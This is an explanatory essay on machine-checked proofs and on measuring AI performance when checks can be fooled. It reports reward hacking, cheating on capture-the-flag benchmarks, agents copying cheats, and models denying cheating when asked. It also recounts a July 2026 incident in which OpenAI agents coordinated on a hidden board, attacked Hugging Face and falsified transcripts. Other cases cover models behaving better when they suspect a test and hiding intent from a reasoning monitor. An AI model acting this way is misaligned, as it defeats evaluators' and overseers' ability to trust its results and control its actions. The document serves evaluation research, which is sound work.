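A mathematical statement is often much shorter than its proof, so checking the proof by machine can save a lot of reading. It can also expose gaps in accepted texts. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) translated a large part of statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well models generalise from data, into about 30,000 lines of Lean. They planned the proofs and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them, which took about 500 hours of supervised work. To get the proofs accepted by Lean, they had to state conditions that standard textbooks leave implicit and fill in steps that the textbooks skip.

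By May 2026, the process could be much faster. Pegden's system, using GPT-5.5, translated the paper on Ramsey numbers in about two days and finished three days after the paper appeared online. The two projects differ too much in size and subject to compare directly, but a three-day delay is short enough that mathematicians could make machine checking part of their first assessment of a new result.

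In December 2026, OpenAI published a machine-checked disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, one of the main open problems in topology. The conjecture concerns four-dimensional spaces that can be continuously deformed into a sphere, here the four-dimensional counterpart of an ordinary sphere's surface. It holds that every smooth space of this kind can be matched one-to-one with the sphere, with no corners or kinks in either direction. An internal model disproved the conjecture by constructing an exception.

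*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) shows that a reader has to take little of the formal work on trust. OpenAI's Lean files contain 327,902 lines, but a topologist who can read Lean could compare the short final theorem with the conjecture and rely on the kernel to check the rest. The theorem is the negation of the conjecture, in a form adapted from the one in Mathlib, and the settings for Comparator allow only the three standard axioms. A poorly chosen definition inside the proof could make the proof harder to follow, but it could not make the final theorem false, because the theorem's meaning does not depend on it. The settings leave off an optional second checker that would protect against a kernel bug.

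The release also shows how narrow a formally checked claim can be. OpenAI published six papers, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that a public build accepted the Lean proof, which covers only the existence of one exception. The papers also contain arguments that there are infinitely many exceptions, and give the exact value of a geometric quantity for one of them. Lean's acceptance of the main theorem is not direct evidence for these other results, even though the same model produced them.

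The lead paper uses a different argument from the one Lean checked. It distinguishes the new space from the sphere using Khovanov homology, a tool that originated in the study of knots. The Lean proof instead counts monopoles, which are solutions to certain equations from physics. Kim Morrison, who helped develop the mathematics behind the Khovanov homology approach, noted that it had no Lean proof yet and joked, "so maybe it is nonsense!" The remark appears in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026), which also gives a detailed plan for a Lean version and invites mathematicians and their AI systems to complete it.

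## Models that pass the check without doing the task

The Lean prover that learned to edit the files around a theorem is an example of reward hacking, or raising the measured score without doing the intended task. The faulty leap-year function, by contrast, passed its tests by accident, because nobody had tested the year 1900. Its author need not have known anything about the tests. How often such accidents happen depends mainly on how thorough the tests are, while the rate of reward hacking also depends on whether the model has found a way past the check and tends to use it.

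### How training makes a rare flaw common

Training on a pass-or-fail reward makes passing outputs more likely, regardless of why they pass. The update formula for majority votes applies here too, except that the factor e^(1/b) now multiplies the probability of every passing output. The table shows a made-up example with b = 1. The check accepts every correct output, and the model starts with a 1% chance of using a trick that also passes.

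| Problem | Full updates | Correct | Wrong but passes | Wrong and fails | Pass rate q | False accept rate a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 0 | 30% | 1% | 69% | 31% | 1% |
| Easier | 5 | 95% | 3% | 1% | 99% | 68% |
| Harder | 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% | 1% | 1% |
| Harder | 5 | 6% | 57% | 38% | 62% | 60% |

On the easier problem, training mostly produces correct solutions. On the harder one, the trick is ten times as common as a correct solution both before and after training, so it accounts for most of the passes. The false accept rate rises steeply on both problems because training removes wrong outputs that fail the check and keeps those that pass. An evaluator who corrected the final pass rate on the harder problem using the false accept rate from before training would estimate the accuracy at about 62%, when it is 6%.

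A finished model can still use tricks it learned in training when evaluators run it. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that evaluators therefore need to look for loopholes in their tasks, as developers already do. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), models exploited bugs in scoring code but disavowed such strategies when asked about them, so misunderstanding the task does not explain all of this behaviour.

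### Cheating on cybersecurity tasks

Cybench is a collection of capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The scoring program checks whether the flag is right, but not how the agent obtained it. For *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues ran 22 models with web access on 23 of these tasks. They counted it as cheating if a model searched for published solutions, or if it looked for the flag or the scoring files in the test environment instead of attacking the target.

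A language model read every transcript of an agent's messages and actions. It missed signs of cheating in transcripts with more than 100 messages, so the researchers added a program that searched for suspicious phrases and commands. The language model then reconsidered the cases where the two gave different results, and a person settled the rest.

When the prompt did not mention cheating, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) showed signs of it, and 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but the solve rate, the share of tasks passed without signs of cheating, was 26.1%. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks and showed signs of cheating on eight of them.

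The researchers repeated the test with two instructions. The standard one told models to exploit the actual vulnerability and not to look for the flag or solution elsewhere. The severe one listed prohibited actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. The last column counts every pass with signs of cheating as a wrong output.

| Instruction | Pass rate | Solve rate | Share of passes with cheating | Tasks with a cheating attempt | False accept rate a |
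|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% | 33.0% | 21% |
| Standard | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% | 18.6% | 10% |
| Severe | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 3% |

A few sentences in the prompt reduced the scoring program's false accept rate from 21% to 3%, even though the program was the same in every row. The standard instruction barely changed the pass rate, so an evaluator who looked only at the pass rate would have missed a ten-point rise in clean solutions.

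A model that cheats on a task might still have been able to solve it. Without an instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 tasks, but Opus solved only 8 of them cleanly and GPT-5.5 solved 15. With the standard instruction, Opus solved 20 tasks cleanly and GPT-5.5 solved 17. Each model attempted each task only once per instruction, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that differences of up to four tasks could be chance, but Opus's rise from 8 to 20 is well beyond that. The solve rate of 26.1% is therefore closer to a lower limit on the models' ability than to a measure of it.

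Some of the cheating was also ambiguous, because no rule in the first condition prohibited web searches, and the audit counted searching for a solution as cheating even if the search found nothing useful. Still, if a model may have passed by using a downloaded solution, the pass is poor evidence of hacking skill, whether or not the model broke a rule.

Even with the severe instruction, eight models passed at least one task by cheating. Web searches for solutions fell from 161 tasks to 25, but attempts to find answers in the test environment rose from 15 to 20. In seven cases, a model mentioned the instruction and then broke it. In an example from MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the model was asked to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. The request may have failed partly because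 it did not list any prohibited actions.

### Why earlier audits found less

Earlier audits of Cybench found little cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues report that NIST found it in about 0.3% of its logs, and that a study called Meerkat found it in 16 of 464 successful attempts, or 3.4%. The newer audit found a higher rate partly because it defined cheating more broadly. Meerkat counted a web search only if the model retrieved a solution, whereas the newer audit counted any search for one, as well as attempts to find answers in the test environment.

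A likely reason for the high figure of 37.1% is that Kouremetis and colleagues' first condition had no instruction against cheating, while earlier evaluations may have included one by default. With the severe instruction, 5.9% of passes involved cheating, much closer to Meerkat's 3.4%. The models also differed, so the figures do not show how much each factor contributed. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted failed attempts to cheat, but these cannot explain the 37.1%, which is a share of passes.

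The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on its own capture-the-flag tasks, which had explicit rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five tried to cheat, with no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it did so. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. In the Cybench study, the same model attempted to cheat on 56.5% of tasks with no instruction, 30.4% with the standard instruction and 8.7% with the severe one. A model's cheating rate can therefore change with the prompt and the tasks.

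Closing loopholes in the environment can help more than giving models instructions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models with access to tools on tasks that had possible shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. According to a summary by Kouremetis and colleagues, the models had no internet access, the highest exploit rate was 13.9%, and making the environment more secure cut exploits by 87.7%.

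### One model, three very different scores

Evaluators who detect cheating must still decide how to score it. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up.

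| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Counting attempts in which the model cheated as failures underestimates the model if it could have done some of those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes credits it with tasks it did not do. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement and judged the model's ability partly from other benchmarks and the general trend.

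### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents often work in teams and read one another's solutions, so they can learn each other's tricks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while a cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

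When agents using gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any work by teammates. Vaid found that the increase came from one sentence telling teams that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions omitted it.

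When the shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats made copying less common but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them (34%) still cheated. Agents may have taken acceptance as permission, but even a rejected cheat showed them code that passed the faulty test. The effect was not universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

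Some of the effect carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one agent that always cheated. Agents could see the code of six neighbours but were not told whether it had been accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating does not always persist.

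These results come from programming problems with a deliberate fault, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. They still show that a false accept rate measured on isolated agents may not apply to a team. Also, if 200 agents pass because they copied one trick, their passes are not 200 independent observations, so the usual standard error will be much too small.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

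In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified software vulnerability and retrieve a flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

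Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, because the specified vulnerability could not be used to break into the target. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so most of their collective work went into finding a general way around this supposed check. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work, and that its main purpose seemed to be learning how the scorer worked rather than stealing answers.

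As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented the check, so the generated flags would have passed. The agents did not use this cheat because they overestimated the scorer. Even a more careful scorer might not have been safe, because the agents studied ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An audit that relies on transcripts therefore needs a record that the agents cannot change.

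Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and their data left out some of the relevant activity. The counts are therefore approximate, but the main events are clear.

### Do the newest models cheat less?

In early December 2026, news reports said that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. It covers 20 models and measures how often each one cheats when acting as an agent, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data.

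Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists the main results.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests real progress on these scenarios, and the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance. Smaller differences are less certain, since the 95% interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to developers.

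The tracker also counts some behaviour that does not inflate a score. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. A low rate is therefore encouraging, but it does not give the false accept rate of any other benchmark. The ranking of models can also change when the temptations differ. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, LessWrong, 2026) found average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5, although the two tie in Gray Swan's results.

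### When a model suspects a test

A model may also have a low cheating rate because it thinks it is being tested. Peralice took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added a sentence saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls these results very tentative because the work took only a couple of days. The added sentence may also have hinted that the model should behave well, so the experiment does not show how often Fable suspects a test without being told.

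Suppose nevertheless that a model cheats 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 90% of evaluation runs but only 10% of real tasks, its measured rate will be

0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34% = 9.7%

and its rate in real use will be

0.1 × 7% + 0.9 × 34% = 31.3%

More evaluation runs would make the 9.7% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 31.3%. If the next version recognised tests more often, its measured rate would fall even with no change in how it behaved in each situation.

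When a model avoids cheating because it expects scrutiny, the evaluator gets cleaner evidence of which tasks it can do. But the same run can be poor evidence of how honest the model is when it doesn't expect scrutiny. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment, and warned that if future models show far fewer visible faults, they may have learned to evade detection.

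### Reading transcripts

Unlike a pass rate, a transcript can show how an agent got its answer. Asking the agent is much less reliable. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited, the models did not consistently acknowledge their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. An evaluator therefore has to check the agent's actions, and any cheating the evaluator misses makes the measured cheating rate too low.

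Rewarding a model for transcripts that look clean can make the transcripts less informative. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning to detect reward hacking. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, models under strong optimisation continued to cheat but learned to pass the monitor's check by writing reasoning that hid their intent.

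### Tasks with no honest solution

An evaluator can avoid having to interpret transcripts by using tasks that no honest agent can pass. One way is to make a test contradict the written instructions. True accuracy p is then zero, and the pass-rate formula q = a + p(1−r−a) reduces to

q = a

Every pass is a false accept, so the pass rate directly measures how often the model gets a wrong output through the check. ImpossibleBench uses this method for programming. Kouremetis and colleagues report that stricter instructions reduced cheating on the benchmark from over 85% to as low as 1%.

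The cheating rate on impossible tasks does not carry over to ordinary ones. An agent that could solve an ordinary task honestly has less reason to cheat, as the easier problem in the training example showed. A capable model may also recognise that a task is impossible and suspect that it is being tested. The evaluator should let the agent report that a task is impossible, since otherwise even an honest agent has no good way to finish.

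Tasks that are impossible by accident can cause trouble outside the test, as they did at OpenAI. In a similar case at AISI, a model given a misconfigured, unsolvable task ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, but AISI reports no damage. Evaluators should therefore make tasks impossible only on purpose, and run them in a well-isolated environment.

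### A second check that the model never trained against

A developer can also keep a second check out of training and compare how the two pass rates change. Both should rise if the model gets better at the task, but if it has only found a trick that fools the first check, the second pass rate should stay about the same or fall. In the unit-test study that Gupta and Joshi survey, such a comparison showed that the training reward was inflated, without anyone having to identify specific cheats.

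Hidden tests are less useful for deciding whether a particular program cheats. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems on which cheating was easy, then compared several detectors with human review. A language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. An honest program with a bug can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, so failing the hidden tests does not by itself show that a program cheats.

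The two checks must also have different weaknesses. If two test suites rely on the same file, for example, a model that can change that file can pass both without doing the task. Like a held-out test set, the second check must stay out of both the reward and decisions about which version to keep.

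## Questions whose answers nobody knows

Holding back a second check does not help if the check cannot recognise a right answer, which is a common problem with unsolved questions. These questions are still attractive as tests because, if a question really is unsolved, the training data cannot contain its solution, and a correct answer is useful in its own right. What an evaluator can learn from an attempt depends on how people check it. A short calculation confirms some answers, experts have to read others, and many questions have no decisive check.

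### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of n numbers into another list of n numbers using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near a point. A non-zero determinant means the map is invertible near that point, as Terence Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) explains. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, a second polynomial map reverses the first one completely.

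In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, found a counterexample with the help of Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The map turns (x, y, z) into (a, b, c), where

a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) lists three points that the map sends to the same point.

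| Input (x, y, z) | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

A map that sends three points to the same point cannot be reversed. Confirming that the determinant is −2 everywhere is routine algebra, though tedious by hand. Ramos and colleagues checked both parts in Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean, within a day of the announcement. They also extended the example to every dimension above three by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional conjecture is still open.

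The counterexample is right however Alpöge found it, so nobody has to trust the model. For the same reason, checking it doesn't show how much of the work the model did. Alpöge worked with the model, and his announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. The result shows what skilled people can achieve with Fable 5, which may be more than Fable 5 would achieve alone.

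### A proof that experts have to read

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He believed that, for any fixed ε > 0, the number could not exceed n^(1+ε) once n was large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this without human help by showing that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs.

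Nobody could confirm the disproof of the unit distance conjecture by drawing points and counting the pairs one unit apart. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the proof in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The extra factor n^ε then reaches 2 only when n, the number of points, has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. The evidence is therefore the proof itself, which relies on advanced number theory.

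The nine mathematicians who wrote these remarks checked the proof and shortened it. One of them, Victor Wang, thinks the checking went smoothly because the argument fits into a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one in detail. If so, counts of expert-confirmed proofs will favour models that write short proofs. *Beyond the Library* (2026) later added a machine check, using 14,831 lines of Lean that assume two earlier theorems.

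The mathematicians disagree somewhat about what the proof shows. Arul Shankar considers it evidence that models can have original ideas and carry them through. W. T. Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he did not claim this had happened. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the right group of experts could have found the counterexample in a similar time, but nobody had a reason to assemble such a group, since most people thought the conjecture was true.

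The unit distance proof is thus strong evidence that the model can find and complete a difficult argument, but weaker evidence that it can solve problems that need new theory. Gowers expected AI to solve problems that would be harder to explain away. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) notes that by October, AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and a long-standing conjecture about percolation.

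### Ten successes out of how many?

Wood also notes that we can't tell from a published success how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Another of the nine, Daniel Litt, observes that the best autonomous results so far have come from running models on whole lists of problems, of which they solved some. If one model solves 10 of 20 problems and another solves 10 of 1,000, their developers can announce the same number of breakthroughs, although the success rates are 50% and 1%.

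To measure how often a model solves open problems, an evaluator has to fix the list of problems in advance and report every attempt, as in the test of GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on conjectures in geometric analysis. Even then, the rate applies only to similar problems.

### Four judges and no answer key

Most open problems are harder to score than this, because experts have not had time to read the answers. In *OpenProblemBench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, with up to 12 hours per problem and no internet access. Four judges then decided independently whether each solution was complete. For five of the models, the table shows how many problems each judge considered solved.

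| Judge | GPT-6-Astra | GPT-5.6-Sol | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 15 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Kimi-K3 | 13 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

All four judges put GPT-6-Astra first, but they disagree about the size of its lead. GPT-6-Astra solved fifteen times as many problems as GLM-5.3 according to GPT-5.6-Sol, but one and a half times as many according to GLM-5.3 itself. GPT-5.6-Sol accepted every GPT-6-Astra solution that any other judge accepted, yet it was the strictest judge of other developers' models. We can't tell from the verdicts whether GPT-5.6-Sol favours its own family or notices errors that the other judges miss.

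The eight GPT-6-Astra solutions on which the judges agreed unanimously are the most promising, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may share errors. One of the solutions shows how this can happen. Kimi-K3 wrote a program for a counting problem and a brute-force program to check it. Both used the same incorrect convention, so they agreed, and only a separate mathematical identity exposed the error. Li and colleagues recommend that experts grade a sample of the solutions without seeing the judges' verdicts. The sample should include solutions that all the judges rejected, since otherwise nobody would find the false rejections.

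### Unanswered questions from the internet

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, took a similar approach with everyday questions. They started with about three million unanswered questions from 80 sites on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network. Using simple rules, they kept only questions that were at least two years old, had many views and votes, and had no answers, which left 33,916.

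Next, GPT-4o tried to answer each question, and o4-mini estimated how likely the answer was to be right and whether an expert could solve the question. The filter removed questions that seemed too easy, unclear or subjective. Human reviewers then picked 500 of the remaining 7,685. Most of these are about science and mathematics, but some ask for things like the title of a half-remembered science fiction book.

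Some of these questions may be unanswered only because few experts saw them. The filter also removed questions that GPT-4o appeared to have answered correctly, so a model's success rate on these 500 questions will not match its rate on unanswered questions in general.

To score the answers, Nie and colleagues built validators, which are judges that combine several verdicts. A validator can ask three things about an answer:

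- whether it is correct and complete
- whether it contains factual or logical errors
- whether a model that sees only the answer can reconstruct the original question, which catches answers to some other question

The validator can repeat each check or prompt the judge to reconsider its verdict. It can then accept an answer if a majority of the verdicts are positive, or only if all of them are. In the main design, an answer has to pass the three checks in sequence, and each check requires three positive verdicts out of three.

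### Choosing validators on a stand-in

Nobody could measure the validators' errors on the unsolved questions, so Nie and colleagues compared the validators on 500 answers to questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions with known answers. They hid the known answers from the validators. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the validator accepts, or 1−r.

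| Validator | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one simple prompt | 21.6% | 13.3% | 90.8% |
| o3, one simple prompt | 58.1% | 20.7% | 78.5% |
| o3, three checks with three verdicts each | 81.7% | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| o3, three checks with five verdicts each | 81.5% | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both must accept | 85.4% | 40.0% | 24.6% |

The accuracy column is misleading. The percentages imply that only 65 of the 500 answers were correct, so a validator that rejected every answer would be 87% accurate, higher than any in the table. The best validator accepted 40 answers, of which 16 were right and 24 were wrong, and it rejected the other 49 correct answers. Its false accept rate a was 5.5% and its false reject rate r was 75%. By the pass-rate formula, a ten-point gain in true accuracy would raise its pass rate by only about two points.

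Repeating each check more often did not reliably help. With five verdicts per check instead of three, o3's precision and recall both fell. The ranking of the answering models also depended heavily on the validator, and each of four models came first under at least one validator. The o3 pipeline reproduced the true ranking and largely removed judges' tendency to overrate their own and related models, but an evaluator without an answer key could not have known which ranking to believe.

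### When accuracy on the stand-in carries over

A validator's error rates on the exam apply to unsolved questions only if the models make similar mistakes on both. Nie and colleagues tested this on 30 Stack Exchange questions with known answers and found a pattern of accuracy similar to that on the exam. However, people had already answered those 30 questions, so they may differ from the unsolved ones. On the unsolved questions, a common mistake was to cite references that do not exist, and the validators missed it because they did not search the web.

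Even with identical error rates, precision would change. It depends on the share p of answers that are correct, because a test with few correct answers gives the validator many more chances to accept a wrong one:

precision = p(1−r) / (p(1−r) + (1−p)a)

The table applies the best validator's error rates to tests of increasing difficulty.

| True accuracy p | Pass rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (the exam) | 8.0% | 40% |
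| 5% | 6.5% | 19% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 8% |
| 0% | 5.5% | 0% |

The pass rate barely changes, even though a pass means something completely different. A model that cannot answer any of the questions still passes 5.5% of them.

The strongest model, o3-pro, gave answers that passed the judges on 15% of the 500 unsolved questions. Across all models, 144 questions had at least one answer that passed. By September 2025, human reviewers had checked 91 of these questions and found a correct answer to 10, or 11%. Wrong answers are easier to confirm than right ones, so this sample leans towards wrong answers. The share across all 144 questions would be 44% if the other 53 all turned out to have correct answers, and 7% if none did. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer judges will make fewer errors, but precision will still fall whenever the questions get harder faster than the judges improve.

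The validator still saved the reviewers work, since they could ignore the 356 questions without a passing answer. Ten people who had waited at least two years got an answer. But ten successes, with four from the best model, are too few to tell which model is better.

### Judging a solution by its consequences

Mathematicians sometimes gain confidence in an unproved claim because it leads to correct results elsewhere. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, turned this idea into a scoring method. They show a model the hard problem and one proposed solution, then ask it to solve a related problem with a known answer. They repeat this many times, and the solution's score is

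U = correct attempts at the related problems / all attempts

Suppose the model succeeds in 40 of 64 attempts after reading solution A but only 12 of 64 after reading solution B. Then A scores 0.63 and B scores 0.19, so A is more likely to be right.

One of their problems is to calculate a number associated with a symmetry group called D₈. The correct solution counts certain subsets of the group and gets 11,504. Another solution mistakenly counts a different kind of object and gets 170. A related problem is to calculate the corresponding number for another group, E₇, for which the answer is known. A model that imitates the wrong solution will probably count the wrong objects again, and comparing its result with the known answer will reveal the mistake.

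Son and colleagues tested the method on 70 research-level problems written by mathematics faculty, who also wrote solutions and up to two related problems for each. Each problem had nine solutions written by models, four correct and five incorrect. People had checked both the reasoning and the final answers. The table compares the method with an ordinary judge, in which the same model scores each solution from 1 to 10. Both used 64 runs per solution.

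| Model | Top-ranked solution correct: judge | Top-ranked solution correct: consequences | AUROC: judge | AUROC: consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% | 65.8% | 76.2% |

A random choice would be correct a little less than half the time. Reward models, which developers train to score the quality of outputs, did worse than most of the judges. The best of the four had an AUROC of 67.9%. The worst had 20.8%, so it usually scored wrong solutions above right ones, though it had only one run per solution.

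The judges were especially poor at recognising the experts' solutions, which were often brief. As a judge, gpt-oss-120B scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one on only 49% of the problems, compared with 83% for the consequence-based method. Son and colleagues also examined 112 wrong solutions that the judge had rated above average and the consequence-based method had rated below average. About 71% skipped steps that a reader would need, and 31% relied on a named result without giving its conditions. Such solutions can look convincing but give a model little help with the next problem.

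The method needs related problems of the right difficulty. On a set of easier competition problems, the judge's top choice was correct 93.5% of the time and the method's only 85.6%, because the model could solve the related problems regardless of which solution it had read. Writing related problems with reliable answers also takes expert work, and the researchers paid about $600 for each package of a problem, its variants and their solutions. A wrong solution can also score well if its approach is sound and its single error does not affect the related problems.

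An evaluator also can't tell how good a model is from the method's rankings alone, because it ranks the solutions to one problem, and some solution will come first even if all of them are wrong. Deciding whether a solution is correct requires a threshold score, which Son and colleagues fitted using true labels. The scores from gpt-oss-120B then classified 73.5% of solutions correctly, compared with 64.7% for its scores as a judge. They have not yet tested the method on problems that neither mathematicians nor models have solved.

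### A verifier whose criticisms also get checked

Another way to grade proofs in ordinary language is to train a model on experts' grades. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded proofs of competition problems as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 0 (seriously flawed). The researchers trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and then give a grade. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its grade s′ and the expert's grade s:

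reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

This reward gives a verifier full marks for grading a flawed proof correctly, even if the faults it lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the criticisms too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults exist and justify the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's rating. The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate. But the meta-verifier's ratings were used both in the reward and to measure the improvement, so part of the increase may come from criticisms that get higher ratings without being more accurate.

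The researchers then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. At first, this model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They changed the reward so that 76% depended on the proof and 24% on the accuracy of the model's assessment of it. A worthless proof can receive 0.24 if the model rates it as worthless, but receives nothing if the model rates it as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1.

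For the hardest problems, the final model checked each candidate proof 64 times. If each check had a 10% chance of catching an error, all 64 would miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the model never recognises that kind of error, repeating the check doesn't help.

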